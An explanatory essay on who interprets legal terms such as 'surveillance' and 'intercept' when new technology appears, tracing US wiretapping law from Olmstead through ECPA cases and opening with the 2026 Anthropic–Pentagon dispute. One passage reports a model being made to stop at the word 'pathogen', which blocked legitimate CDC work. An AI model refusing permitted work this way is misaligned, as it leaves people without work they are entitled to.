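# Who Defines Prohibited Uses of AI When Technology Outruns the Law

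## What does it mean for technology to outrun a legal definition?

Laws, government directives and commercial contracts restrict many uses of artificial intelligence with terms such as "surveillance", "intercept" and "autonomous weapon". The drafters chose these terms with particular machines and harms in mind. Technology outruns a definition when engineers build something the drafters never pictured and the wording stays the same. An official, a company lawyer, a judge or, lately, an AI model must then work out whether the term covers the new thing. Interpretive authority is the power to say what such a term covers, either first, in daily practice, or finally, in a way that binds everyone else. No single body in the United States holds all of this authority.

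The question became urgent in 2026, when the US Department of War (the Department of Defense until September 2025) designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers government systems. The designation came after Anthropic refused to authorize mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare, according to a federal appeals court order reproduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). A change in technology underlay the dispute. The government could already buy location records and browsing histories, but it struggled to analyse them at scale until AI made this easier, according to a March 2026 commentary from the Internet Governance Project. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, said in Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* that "illegal surveillance of Americans" seems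 a simple phrase, yet "whole armies of lawyers" are trying to interpret it.

### The layers of rules

A restriction on AI can sit at any of several levels. For present purposes the levels differ mainly in who can change the text.

| Layer | What it is | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | The supreme law | Usually two-thirds of both houses of Congress, then three-quarters of the states |
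| Statute | An act of Congress | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto |
| Regulation | A binding rule that an agency makes under power from a statute | The agency, usually after public comment |
| Directive | An internal order of a government department | The department, with no vote in Congress |
| Contract | An agreement between, say, a vendor and a department | Both parties together |
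| Usage policy | A vendor's contractual list of what customers may not do with its AI | The vendor, unless a customer's contract fixes the wording |

States have their own constitutions and statutes, and judges add common law, the body of rules that grows out of past decisions. In *Structuring Techlaw* (2021), the law professors Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard rank constitutional provisions above statutes and statutes above common law, with regulations, executive orders and industry custom complicating the ranking.

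A lower layer of rules can add to the prohibitions in higher layers but cannot remove any, and vendors' usage policies routinely add them. An any-lawful-use clause, a contract term that lets the government use an AI system for anything the law permits, removes those added prohibitions. The remaining limits then depend on how someone interprets the higher rules, some of which the department itself wrote.

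Crootof and Ard doubt that a prohibition is safest in text that is hard to change, because a rule that nobody can easily update also runs a greater risk of becoming useless. When Congress fails to amend an old statute, agencies, courts and companies still apply it to new technology, and they update it through interpretation.

### A drone in Hart's park

The standard illustration comes from H.L.A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that people can communicate with a general word only if it has a core of standard instances, and that a penumbra of debatable cases surrounds this core. These cases share some features with the standard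 instances and lack others, and human invention keeps producing more of them. Whether the rule covers them cannot be settled by logic, so, in Hart's words, "someone must take the responsibility of deciding".

Hart later called this feature of rules open texture. A rule has open texture if it applies clearly to most ordinary cases but is indeterminate in some borderline ones. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*, Hart gave two reasons why more careful drafting cannot remove it. Legislators do not know every combination of facts the future will bring, and they have not fully settled their aims. A council that bans vehicles from a park has decided that quiet matters more than driving there, but not whether quiet matters more than a child's fun with an electric toy car, since the question never came up. Whoever rules on the toy car settles that policy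 question and the meaning of "vehicle" together.

Official guidelines for interpretation reduce the problem but do not remove it, because they are also written in general words. A council could instead freeze the definition by choosing certain features of an ordinary car and treating them as necessary and sufficient for the rule to apply. Hart objected that this decides future cases before anyone knows what they will involve.

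Scholars disagree about how much of the argument rests on the nature of language. Hart took the phrase "open texture" from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who used it for the vagueness that words might show in extreme, hypothetical circumstances. Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, argues that Hart was mainly arguing for a policy that officials should apply rules in a way that leaves them discretion. If Bix is right, a legislature has some choice about how much interpretive authority it gives away, though choosing certainty leads to bad results in cases it did not foresee.

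Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the debate, argued that a rule's language could never settle a case by itself, even in the core. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) retells his example of a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is hard to believe the council meant to keep it out. Fuller's conclusion seems too strong, since a warden can fine the driver of a delivery van without considering what parks are for. But his example does show that a rule's plain words can cover something harmless.

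A delivery drone flying over the park is like a van in that it has a motor, carries goods, is loud and could injure someone. But it has no wheels or driver, and it may never touch the ground.

Suppose the council's lawyers define a vehicle as something that has wheels and travels over ground. The rule then doesn't cover the drone, even if it buzzes picnickers at head height and creates the kind of noise and danger the council wanted to prevent. Crootof and Ard call this underinclusion. It happened with the Audio Home Recording Act, whose drafters did not expect people to play music on computers and left out recordings on a computer's hard drive. MP3 players copied music to and from hard drives, so the Act did not cover them, and it had lost its practical effect less than six years after Congress passed it. Some companies look for such gaps. The television company Aereo designed its whole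 broadcasting system around what it took to be a loophole in copyright law.

A broader definition, such as any powered device that carries things, would cover the drone, but it would also cover a drone carrying a defibrillator to a collapsed jogger. This problem is called overinclusion. US safety rules, for example, require commercial trucks to stop for at least ten hours a day so that the driver can rest, which is of doubtful value for a driverless truck. A single definition can also cover both too much and too little. Course notes from Pomona College describe a judge who reasons from past cases that a vehicle has four wheels, moves on land and propels itself. That definition would allow helicopters to land in the park but ban large battery-powered toy cars.

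In other cases nobody can tell whether the rule applies. Hart's rule forbids taking a vehicle "into" the park, and a drone hovering thirty metres up may or may not be in it. American property law is similarly unclear. Landing a drone on a neighbour's lawn is trespass, but Crootof and Ard reported in 2021 that courts had yet to make clear how far above the lawn the owner's rights extend. Until a court does, drone operators have to guess whether flying over the lawn is trespass, and those with delivery businesses will probably assume it isn't.

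However, *Technology Law* (2025), a coursebook by Crootof and Ard, calls the belief that law cannot keep up with technology a false trope, because legal systems absorb most inventions with little difficulty. For example, existing speed limits clearly apply to a new model of Honda Civic.

### What the rule is, what it should be, and who decides

People who argue about such cases often talk past one another. Crootof and Ard distinguish three kinds of uncertainty that can help them notice when they do. Application uncertainty is doubt about whether and how an existing rule applies. Normative uncertainty is doubt about whether the rule, once applied, still does what it should. Institutional uncertainty is doubt about which body has the authority, competence and legitimacy to answer these questions.

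One example is a self-driving car on a highway where legislators set the speed limit with human drivers in mind. Whether the limit should apply to the car depends on its purpose. If it exists because people react slowly at high speed, perhaps it should not apply, but if it exists to cut pollution, it should. Somebody has to choose between those answers. Courts can extend the rule to the new car but have no general power to make law. Legislatures have that power but lack an agency's expertise. The federal highway safety agency knows roads but may not be an expert on robots.

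The categories overlap, and people can exploit that. Crootof and Ard warn that people may, accidentally or deliberately, present a judgment about what the law should be as a neutral finding about what it is. They cite a group of experts on the law of war who considered whether an operation against civilian data counts as an attack on a civilian "object". The experts reasoned that an object must be visible or tangible and concluded that data is not one. On that reading, an army may destroy a bank's digital records even though it may not destroy a bank branch. In interpreting a word, these unelected experts also made policy on what armies may destroy.

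The way people describe a legal problem can influence how they solve it. Crootof and Ard borrow a classroom puzzle in which there is one set of rules for houses and another for boats, and someone invents the houseboat. A lawyer may call this an overlap, because both sets of rules plausibly apply, or a gap, because neither suits a floating home. Calling it an overlap favours clarifying the old rules, while calling it a gap favours writing new ones. People make the same kind of choice when they describe an AI system as "already covered" or "unregulated".

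Doubt about which institution should regulate a technology also grows when many share a field. Crootof and Ard count at least ten federal agencies that arguably have some claim to regulate a modern John Deere tractor, since it runs on software. Military AI has a similar problem with vocabulary. In *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, Warner and Romansky (2026) called for common terms across the armed services, government agencies and other countries.

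### Technology-neutral and technology-specific drafting

Drafters influence how often these doubts arise and who resolves them. A technology-neutral rule applies to conduct whatever tools people use. Copyright law, for instance, restricts copying by any method, including methods not yet developed. A technology-specific rule names a device or a narrow use of it. Most rules fall between the two. Crootof and Ard illustrate the range with four bans, each more neutral than the last: AK-47s in the park, guns, weapons, and activities that might hurt others.

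A technology-neutral rule can be precise. An ordinance against noise above 50 decibels at night sets an exact limit without naming any technology, whereas a requirement that people use leaf blowers courteously is vague even though it names one. If Hart's council had banned loud or dangerous activities instead of vehicles, people would need to ask how loud or dangerous the drone is, rather than whether it is a vehicle.

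The choice between a specific rule and a neutral one also affects who decides how the law treats new devices. Lawmakers keep most of the control with a specific rule, but they must amend the rule when a new device appears. With a neutral rule, the people who apply it make that decision, including the companies it regulates.

### Four powers over one word

Defining "surveillance" involves at least four powers: to write the term, to apply it first, to give it a final interpretation, and to enforce an interpretation in practice.

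Congress writes the terms of statutes. It can also delegate to an agency the power to define a term or fill in details. A department writes its own directives. A vendor writes its usage policy and negotiates the rest of a contract with the customer. AI models have no recognized part in writing binding terms.

The first person to apply a legal definition to a new technology is often whoever must act before anyone has ruled on it. Hart stressed that law depends on private people applying rules to themselves without asking an official, and that under a vague standard such as "reasonable care" they may learn only afterwards, from a court, that they broke it. For AI, the definition may first be applied by an agency's lawyer, a vendor's compliance staff, or the model itself when it helps with a request or refuses it. This first interpretation binds nobody, but it remains the only one if no one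 challenges it.

Courts normally make the final interpretation of a statute, but only once someone entitled to sue brings a case. A court may defer to another body by accepting its reading or giving it added weight. Congress can change the rule for the future by amending the statute. Lawmakers sometimes name the final interpreter in advance. For example, the treaty that set up the World Trade Organization allows only two of the organization's councils to issue authoritative interpretations. A department that dislikes the prevailing reading of its own directive can rewrite the directive. A vendor has less freedom, because a customer can take a dispute over contract terms to court.

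Enforcement in practice requires control over what happens next, not legal authority. Prosecutors have that control when they bring or drop charges, and an agency has it when it cancels a contract. Technology has given companies much more of it. Crootof and Ard note that car rental firms now use GPS trackers to find out whether customers have driven beyond the permitted area, a term the firms once had little means of policing. An AI vendor can cut off an account or build a limit into the model. According to the Internet Governance Project, Anthropic programmed Claude to stop at the word "pathogen" as a guard against biological weapons, and the restriction interfered with the work of the Centers for Disease Control, which has good reason to study pathogens. Similarly, a drone maker could use software to keep its aircraft out of public parks, including Hart's. That would enforce one reading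 of "vehicle" before any judge had considered it, and a customer who disagreed could complain to the maker or buy a different drone.

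## Who decided what wiretapping meant before 1986?

For sixty years, American attorneys general, presidents, the Supreme Court and Congress all made decisions about what existing legal language forbade when applied to a new technology, telephone wiretapping. For much of that time, the Justice Department's interpretation mattered most in practice.

In 1924 Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone forbade Justice Department staff to tap wires, and the manual of the Bureau of Investigation (later the FBI) listed wiretapping among "unethical tactics". The Church Committee's *Final Report* (1976), the product of a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, describes what followed. The Treasury's Bureau of Prohibition, which enforced the national ban on alcohol, was not bound by Stone's order and tapped telephones extensively. When that bureau moved to the Justice Department in 1930, the department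 had two bureaus with opposite rules. In 1931 Attorney General William Mitchell let both of them tap wires in serious cases, with a senior official's written approval. Neither Congress nor a court had any part in making or ending Stone's ban.

### No entry, no search

The U.S. Supreme Court took up the question in *Olmstead v. United States* (1928). Roy Olmstead ran a bootlegging business in Seattle that sold $176,000 of liquor even in a bad month. Prohibition agents attached small wires to the telephone lines in the basement of his office building and in the streets near his partners' homes. They listened for nearly five months, and their notes filled 775 typed pages.

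The Fourth Amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. The government conceded that the wiretapping was unreasonable if it counted as a search or seizure. The constitutional question was therefore whether the words "search" and "seizure," written in the eighteenth century, covered listening to a telephone line.

In Olmstead v. United States, Chief Justice Taft wrote for a majority of five that the wiretaps were not a search or seizure under the Fourth Amendment. The agents had only listened, without entering a house or office or taking anything tangible. Taft thought the wires were no more part of Olmstead's house than the highways they ran beside, and that anyone who installs a telephone means to project their voice to people outside. He wrote that Congress could make intercepted calls inadmissible as evidence, but that judges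 could not do so by giving the Amendment "an enlarged and unusual meaning".

Justice Louis Brandeis replied in dissent that the Court had never kept to the literal words of the Fourth Amendment. It already protected sealed letters in the mail, and it had found a violation when a visitor quietly took papers from an office, which few people would ordinarily call a search. He saw no real difference between a sealed letter and a private call. If anything, he thought a tap was worse, because it exposed everyone who called the line or was called from it. Brandeis also expected the technology to improve. The government might one day reproduce papers in court without removing them from a drawer, and a rule that depended on physical entry would then protect very little.

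Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes also dissented, objecting that the agents had broken a Washington state law against interception and that the government should not profit from a crime. He was not prepared to say that the "penumbra" of the Amendment covered Olmstead, a word Hart used for debatable cases thirty years later.

Taft's reading of the Constitution lasted 39 years.

### "Intercept and divulge"

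Congress passed the Communications Act in 1934, six years after *Olmstead*, as the U.S. Supreme Court later noted in *Lee v. Florida* (1968). Section 605 provided that no person without the sender's authority "shall intercept any communication and divulge or publish" its existence or contents to any person. Probably few members of Congress thought they were responding to Taft. The Act was meant mainly to give a new commission control over radio and wire communication, the section's wording closely followed a 1927 radio statute, and Congress had not discussed wiretapping in the two years before the Act passed.

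The government relied on this history before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Nardone v. United States* (1937), a case in which federal agents had testified about alcohol smugglers' tapped calls. It argued that Congress knew agents tapped wires, had repeatedly failed to pass bills against it, and would not have banned it without saying so. Justice Owen Roberts answered that the law's phrase "no person" includes federal agents and that reciting a message in court divulges it. He considered whether police should be allowed to tap wires a policy question for Congress.

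Justice George Sutherland, dissenting, thought the word "person" was ambiguous and would have read it to exclude officers pursuing criminals. Roberts accepted that a speed limit does not bind the driver of a fire engine answering an alarm, because applying it there would be absurd. But he did not think it absurd for Congress to decide that some criminals should escape.

Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nardone v. United States* (1939) extended the rule to evidence that agents found by following up on what they heard on a tap. Otherwise, Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned, the police could use unlawful taps for any purpose except quoting the conversations in court. But the accused first had to prove that there had been an unlawful tap.

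### The executive's reading

The Justice Department accepted that it could not use wiretap evidence in court, but it kept tapping. Its lawyers relied on the word "and" in section 605, arguing that the law punished only someone who both intercepted a message and divulged it. They also argued that an agent who passed a message to colleagues inside the federal government had not divulged it.

The text gives this reading some support, since Congress could have written "or". But the statute forbade divulging a message "to any person", which includes an agent's superior. Roberts had also written in 1937 that the plain words forbade anyone to intercept a telephone message without the sender's authority, and he treated disclosure as a further prohibition. Even some of the department's lawyers seem to have understood him that way. A June 1941 memorandum, which the department's Office of Legal Counsel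 (2013) later published, summarized the first *Nardone* decision as holding that a federal officer who tapped telephone wires violated section 605.

The Justice Department may have paused wiretapping after the 1937 decision. Time's *Boards & Bureaus*, written the following week, reported that Attorney General Homer Cummings would authorize no more taps for the time being. But the Church Committee found only one break in official approval between 1931 and 1975, and it came on March 15, 1940, when a new Attorney General, Robert Jackson, banned all wiretapping by the FBI.

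President Franklin Roosevelt overrode the ban on May 21, less than ten weeks later. He interpreted the Supreme Court's ruling himself in a private memorandum to Jackson, writing that he was convinced the Court never meant it to apply to "grave matters involving the defense of the nation". He did not discuss the word "divulge". He authorized Jackson to approve listening devices against people suspected of subversive activities, including spies, and asked him to keep such investigations to a minimum and limit them as far as possible to aliens.

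Jackson then defended the textual argument to Congress, telling a member of the House in March 1941 that "any person, with no risk of penalty, may tap telephone wires" and act on what he heard, provided he did not divulge it. Under this reading, wiretapping was lawful for private individuals as well as for the FBI. His successor, Francis Biddle, said later that year that he would keep to it "until the Courts decided otherwise".

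The courts took a long time to decide what wiretapping meant. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, Supreme Court decisions as late as 1957 appeared to leave open whether interception alone broke the law. Meanwhile, the FBI was using wiretaps, including 519 in 1945.

The limits on the practice loosened too. In 1946 Attorney General Tom Clark asked President Truman to renew Roosevelt's authorization. Clark quoted it but left out the sentence limiting taps to a minimum and to aliens, and he added cases "vitally affecting the domestic security, or where human life is in jeopardy". Truman signed the new version. In 1950 a White House aide noticed the omission and recommended rescinding the new text. Officials drafted a replacement, but Truman never issued it. The broader standard stayed in force until President Johnson confined wiretapping to national security investigations in 1965. Jackson's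 ban also formally remained in place until 1962, when Attorney General Robert Kennedy rescinded it to make the written rule match 22 years of practice.

Section 605 covered only wire and radio communications, so hidden microphones received even less attention. The Supreme Court held in 1942 that a microphone was constitutional if nobody trespassed to install it, and in 1952 the Attorney General refused to authorize any that required trespass. Two years later a new Attorney General, Herbert Brownell, reversed this for internal security cases. He wrote that the department should choose whichever reading of the law would let the FBI use microphones as best served the national interest. The Church Committee noted that he cited no legal support. Brownell also did not require the Attorney General to approve each microphone, so the FBI could often avoid the approval rule for wiretaps by planting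 a bug instead.

Congress knew about the wiretapping, at least in outline. In 1954 Brownell asked it to authorize wiretaps without a judge's warrant in national security cases. The House amended the bill to require a warrant, the Justice Department withdrew its support, and the Senate never formally considered it. The executive branch lost little when the bill failed, because it already read the law as permitting warrantless taps, and it continued to use them.

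### 1967 and 1968

The Supreme Court changed the constitutional rule in two 1967 decisions. In *Berger v. New York*, it struck down a state law that let judges authorize eavesdropping for two months at a time without requiring police to specify the crime or the conversations they were after. The Court held that the law lacked the safeguards that the Fourth Amendment requires.

In *Katz v. United States*, FBI agents had fixed a microphone to the outside of a public telephone booth to record a man placing illegal bets. They never entered the booth, so under Taft's rule they had not conducted a search. The Court overruled *Olmstead* and held that they needed a warrant. Later courts adopted the test from Justice John Harlan's concurring opinion, under which the Fourth Amendment applies where a person actually expects privacy and society accepts that expectation as reasonable.

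The new test was technology-neutral because it did not depend on wires, walls or trespass. It also gave judges a good deal of discretion, because they had to decide how much privacy people could reasonably expect when a new device appeared. Justice Hugo Black dissented in *Katz v. United States*, arguing that the Amendment's words could not be stretched to cover overheard conversations. Thirty years earlier, he had voted with the majority in the first *Nardone* case. The two votes are consistent if judges should apply the words lawmakers wrote, as Black believed, whether or not the result favours privacy.

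Congress responded in 1968 with the Wiretap Act, which covered both telephone taps and hidden microphones. Police investigating crimes now needed a court order based on probable cause, which was available only for listed offences and lasted no more than thirty days at a time. The "divulge" argument therefore no longer mattered in practice in ordinary criminal investigations.

The law on national security wiretaps remained unsettled. *Katz* had left open whether they required a warrant, and the 1968 Act provided that nothing in it limited the President's constitutional power to take such measures "as he deems necessary" against foreign attack, the overthrow of the government and similar dangers. Senators explained during the debate that this clause granted no new power, but the Justice Department turned its wording into five criteria for approving wiretaps without a warrant. In 1972 the Supreme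 Court held in the *Keith* case that the clause conferred no power and that the Fourth Amendment required a warrant for surveillance of domestic groups with no foreign connection. The executive branch continued to use its own standards for surveillance of foreign powers and their agents until Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978.

### A statute written for the ear

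The Wiretap Act's own definitions soon caused problems. The Act defined "intercept" as the "aural acquisition" of the contents of a wire or oral communication using a device. "Aural" means by ear, so the definition covered a police officer listening through headphones, but it left out two other kinds of information that the telephone network carried.

In the 1970s, a pen register was a device attached to a telephone line that recorded the numbers dialled from changes in voltage. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the FBI wanted the company's help in installing pen registers on the lines of a suspected gambling operation. The Supreme Court held that the Wiretap Act of 1968 did not apply, because a pen register picked up no speech and so did not acquire the contents of a call, or even show whether anyone answered.

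The drafters knew about the pen register, and the Senate committee's report on the 1968 bill explained that its use would remain permissible. The omission of data was closer to the problem of Hart's park, because the drafters had pictured conversations. When two computers exchanged a file over a telephone line, the transmission contained no human voice, so someone who copied it made no "aural acquisition", however private the file was. The Act did not cover such copying until the 1986 amendments extended it to electronic communications.

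The Constitution did not protect dialled numbers either. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), a woman in Baltimore began receiving threatening calls from a man who said he had robbed her. Police identified a suspect and, without a warrant, had the telephone company record the numbers he dialled. The record showed a call to the victim. The Supreme Court applied the *Katz* test and found no search. The majority reasoned that callers know they convey numbers to the company and so take the risk that it will pass them to the police. Earlier callers had told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and the majority saw no reason to treat automatic switching equipment differently.

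This is the third-party doctrine, under which a person generally has no reasonable expectation of privacy in information voluntarily given to someone else. The Court had applied the same reasoning to bank records in 1976. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in *Smith* that people have no real choice about taking this risk when the alternative is to give up the telephone. His objection grew stronger as people gave companies more personal information, and the Court eventually limited the doctrine for phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Until then, each new service that stored its customers' data could expand what the government might obtain without a warrant, without any judge or legislator deciding that it should.

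### Counting the delay

The telephone was about fifty years old when Taft ruled on wiretapping, and about ninety when *Katz* extended Fourth Amendment protection to calls. The table shows the time between the ruling, directive or statute that left each practice open and the one that prohibited or restricted it.

| Practice | What left it open | What closed or narrowed it | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
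| Using tapped calls as evidence in federal trials | *Olmstead*, 1928 | Section 605, 1934, as applied in *Nardone*, 1937 | 6 to the statute, 9 to the ruling |
| Tapping without physical entry, under the Constitution | *Olmstead*, 1928 | *Katz*, 1967 | 39 |
| Warrantless taps for domestic security | Roosevelt's memorandum, 1940 | *Keith*, 1972 | 32 |
| Warrantless taps on foreign agents in the US | Roosevelt's memorandum, 1940 | FISA, 1978 | 38 |
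| Microphones without the Attorney General's approval | Brownell's memorandum, 1954 | A new Attorney General's instructions, 1965 | 11 |
| Intercepting data that carries no voice | Wiretap Act, 1968 | 1986 amendments | 18 |
| Pen registers without a court order | *Smith*, 1979 | 1986 amendments | 7 |

The shortest gap between a text and a court's ruling on it was three and a half years, from section 605 to the first *Nardone* decision. Prosecutors had used the taps in court, so the defendants knew about them and had a reason to object. Taps used only for intelligence usually led to no trial, and their targets rarely learned of them. The government could therefore keep judges from ruling on its reading of "divulge" by not using the results as evidence.

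Secrecy explains only part of the delay, since Jackson and Brownell both told congressional committees what the department was doing. Congress was also slower to act because it needed a majority, while Roosevelt could act by memorandum.

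## How has the 1986 electronic communications law been stretched to fit later technology?

In 1986, Congress closed two of those gaps, for data and for pen registers, with the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA). The internet then linked only about 50,000 computers, and the Act's new definitions reflected how people used computers at the time. Congress gave no agency the power to update those definitions by regulation, so the Justice Department has had to argue for its readings in court like any other litigant, and it is mostly judges who have stretched the definitions to cover later technology.

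The Electronic Communications Privacy Act has three parts. The first amended the Wiretap Act. Congress widened the definition of "intercept" to "aural or other acquisition" and added the category "electronic communication", which covers nearly any transfer of writing, images or data that does not carry a human voice. The second part, the Stored Communications Act, protects messages and files on a service provider's computers. It punishes people who break in, restricts what providers may disclose voluntarily, and sets out what the government needs to compel disclosure. The third part requires police to get a court order to use a pen register, but a judge must issue it once a government lawyer certifies that the information is relevant to a criminal investigation.

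The Wiretap Act is by far the strictest of the three. Police who want to copy emails as they travel need a wiretap order, which requires them to avoid irrelevant messages where they can. For emails in storage, they need at most an ordinary search warrant. The legal requirements therefore depend heavily on whether a message was in transit or in storage when someone copied it.

### What the drafters had in mind

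In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of Congress, listed five points at which someone could intercept or obtain an email, from the sender's computer to the email company's files, and found that existing law offered little protection. *United States v. Councilman* (2005), a First Circuit appeals decision, traces how Congress responded. Senator Patrick Leahy's first bill put telephone calls and email into a single category. The Justice Department objected. It was willing to accept some extra protection for email in transit, but it wanted to treat a message waiting on a provider's computers like first-class mail, which police can seize with an ordinary warrant. Congress adopted separate definitions for voice and data, and separate rules for storage.

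The storage rules distinguished an "electronic communication service", which lets people send or receive messages, from a "remote computing service", which offers the public computer storage or processing. In 1986 a remote computing service was typically a company with a large computer that handled payrolls or medical records for customers who did not own one. The government needed a warrant to get a message that an electronic communication service had stored for 180 days or less. For an older message, or a file at a remote computing service, it could use a subpoena, which needs no judge's approval in advance, or a court order that required less evidence than a warrant.

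Today the same company usually delivers email and stores it. Gmail, for example, keeps messages for years after delivering them. The Justice Department long argued that once the recipient had opened a message, the provider was merely storing a file, so police could get it without a warrant. On that view, an email could lose protection because someone had read it or had not deleted it.

McCutcheon (2024), in *Impractical and Unconstitutional*, traces the 180-day rule partly to the law of abandoned property. Someone who leaves mail at the post office for a year probably does not want it. But email stays on the provider's server even after its owner has read it, so a message's age is not evidence that the owner has abandoned it. McCutcheon notes that even the Justice Department has conceded that the 180-day line has no principled basis.

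### One email's path

Suppose Amazon emails a rare-book dealer who has an address with a small company called Interloc. The sending computer splits the message into packets. Computers along the route hold each packet in memory, read its destination and pass it on. At some points they reassemble the whole message, copy it and split it again. At Interloc, one program reassembles the message and another, procmail, places it in the dealer's mailbox. Each step takes well under a second, but the dealer might not read the message for a week.

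In March 1990, the Secret Service raided Steve Jackson Games, a Texas publisher of role-playing games. The agents were investigating the copying of a file about a telephone company's emergency call system, and one of the publisher's employees ran a bulletin board where the file had turned up. They took the computer that hosted the publisher's own bulletin board, which had 162 unread private emails on it. A trial judge found that the agents had read and deleted the emails. The publisher argued, roughly, that the agents had intercepted the emails in the ordinary sense of the word, because they took them before the recipients had seen them.

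In *Steve Jackson Games, Inc. v. United States Secret Service* (1994), the Fifth Circuit held that the agents had not intercepted any communications. ECPA's definition of a "wire communication", meaning a voice call, included "any electronic storage of such communication", but its definition of an electronic communication did not mention storage. The judges inferred that taking an electronic communication from storage was not an interception. They also thought it unlikely that Congress wanted police to meet the strict conditions for a wiretap order when the Stored Communications Act let them take the same message with a warrant. Steve Jackson and three other users had already won $1,000 each under the Stored Communications Act, so the ruling did not leave them without compensation.

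The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, has taken both positions on what counts as interception. Robert Konop, an employee of Hawaiian Airlines, ran a restricted website that criticised the company, and a vice-president got in using other people's access. In January 2001 the judges held that viewing a private site this way could be interception, reasoning that a communication in storage is "no more or less private" than one in transmission, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. They withdrew that opinion in August. A year later, in *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines, Inc.* (2002), they followed the Fifth Circuit instead. They considered the objection that computers constantly store email in transit, but said Congress had already rejected it.

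That objection was central to the next case, which involved the real Interloc. In January 1998 its vice-president, Bradford Councilman, had the staff reprogram procmail to copy every message from Amazon before delivering it. He and other employees read thousands of their customers' emails to gain a commercial advantage. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to violate the Wiretap Act. Both sides agreed that the messages were in the memory or on the hard disk of Interloc's computer whenever procmail handled them.

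In *United States v. Councilman* (2004), two of the three First Circuit judges who first heard the appeal decided it on ECPA's definition of "electronic storage", which includes "any temporary, intermediate storage" incidental to transmission. They held that these words covered storage in memory for even an instant. They accepted that technology might have gutted the Act's protections, but thought it "not the province of this court to graft meaning onto the statute".

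The full court reversed them by five votes to two, according to *United States v. Councilman*, a case page from the privacy group EPIC. Judge Kermit Lipez, who had dissented the first time, wrote for the majority. He gave little weight to the difference between the two definitions, because a Senate committee had added storage to the voice definition late, after the House had passed the bill, and only to protect voicemail. Congress had also listed four exceptions to "electronic communication", and brief storage was not one of them. On Councilman's reading, a message would stop being an electronic communication each time it entered a computer and become one again when it left.

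| Where the email is | Fifth Circuit, 1994 | Ninth Circuit, 2002 | First Circuit panel, 2004 | Full First Circuit, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a cable between computers | Can be intercepted | Can be intercepted | Can be intercepted | Can be intercepted |
| In a computer's memory on the way to the mailbox | Cannot, by the court's reasoning | Cannot | Cannot | Can be intercepted |
| In the mailbox | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot | Left open |

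The 2004 judges had a respectable argument from the text, since storage in procmail's working memory is both temporary and intermediate. But their reading left a gap in protection that the Fifth Circuit's did not. The Stored Communications Act exempts conduct that the provider itself authorizes, so Interloc's customers would probably have had no protection from Interloc under either part of ECPA. Orin Kerr, a law professor who represented privacy groups in the case, wrote in a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, *United States v. Councilman*, that the Justice Department and civil liberties groups both wanted the earlier understanding back. Someone had drafted language for Congress to adopt, but the full court's ruling made it unnecessary.

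### Backup copies and open Wi-Fi

Another dispute concerned email that had already been delivered. During a commercial lawsuit, one side used a "patently unlawful" subpoena to get the other side's emails from their internet provider. When the victims sued under the Stored Communications Act, the defendants argued that delivered messages were no longer in "electronic storage". The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004). The Act's definition also covers copies that a provider stores "for purposes of backup protection", and the court reasoned that the provider's copy was a backup because it would let the user download the message again. In the western states, this undercut the Justice Department's view that police could get opened email without a warrant.

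The backup argument works better for people who download their email than for people who read it on a website, where the provider's copy may be the only one. South Carolina's highest court refused in 2012 to treat messages read on the web in a Yahoo account as backups. The Ninth Circuit restated its own reading of "backup" in a later case, *Clare v. Clare*, so an email's protection still depends on where the dispute is heard.

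*Joffe v. Google* (2013) depended on the meaning of "radio communication". From 2007 to 2010, the cars that photographed streets for Google's maps also recorded data from unencrypted home Wi-Fi networks, including emails and passwords. ECPA lets anyone intercept an electronic communication that is "readily accessible to the general public", and it treats most unencrypted "radio communication" as accessible. Wi-Fi uses radio waves, so Google argued that the exception applied. The Ninth Circuit held that Congress had meant mainly broadcasts that people listen to, and that the term did not cover Wi-Fi data. This definition is narrower than the technical one, but Google's reading would have extended a rule about radio listeners to let strangers record whatever a family sent over an open home network.

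### When the Constitution overrides the statute

Sometimes ECPA plainly allowed what the government did, and judges who objected had to turn to the Fourth Amendment. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), investigators had used a subpoena and a court order under the Stored Communications Act, part of ECPA, to get about 27,000 of Steven Warshak's emails from his internet provider. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three nearby states, compared the provider to a post office or a telephone company. It held that customers reasonably expect privacy in the emails a provider stores, and that the Act was unconstitutional so far as it let the government read them without a warrant.

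Warshak could not exclude the emails from his trial, because the investigators had relied on the statute in good faith. But after the ruling, large providers began to insist on warrants for email across the country, although the decision was binding only in the Sixth Circuit. Congress never changed the text of the federal rule, but one regional court and a few companies' legal departments had largely replaced it.

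The Supreme Court ruled similarly on location data in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had used an order under the Act to get 127 days of records showing which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The justices held, by five votes to four, that the FBI had needed a warrant. They declined to apply the third-party doctrine, reasoning that people do not meaningfully volunteer their location by carrying a phone. But they left open whether police could get records for just a few hours without a warrant.

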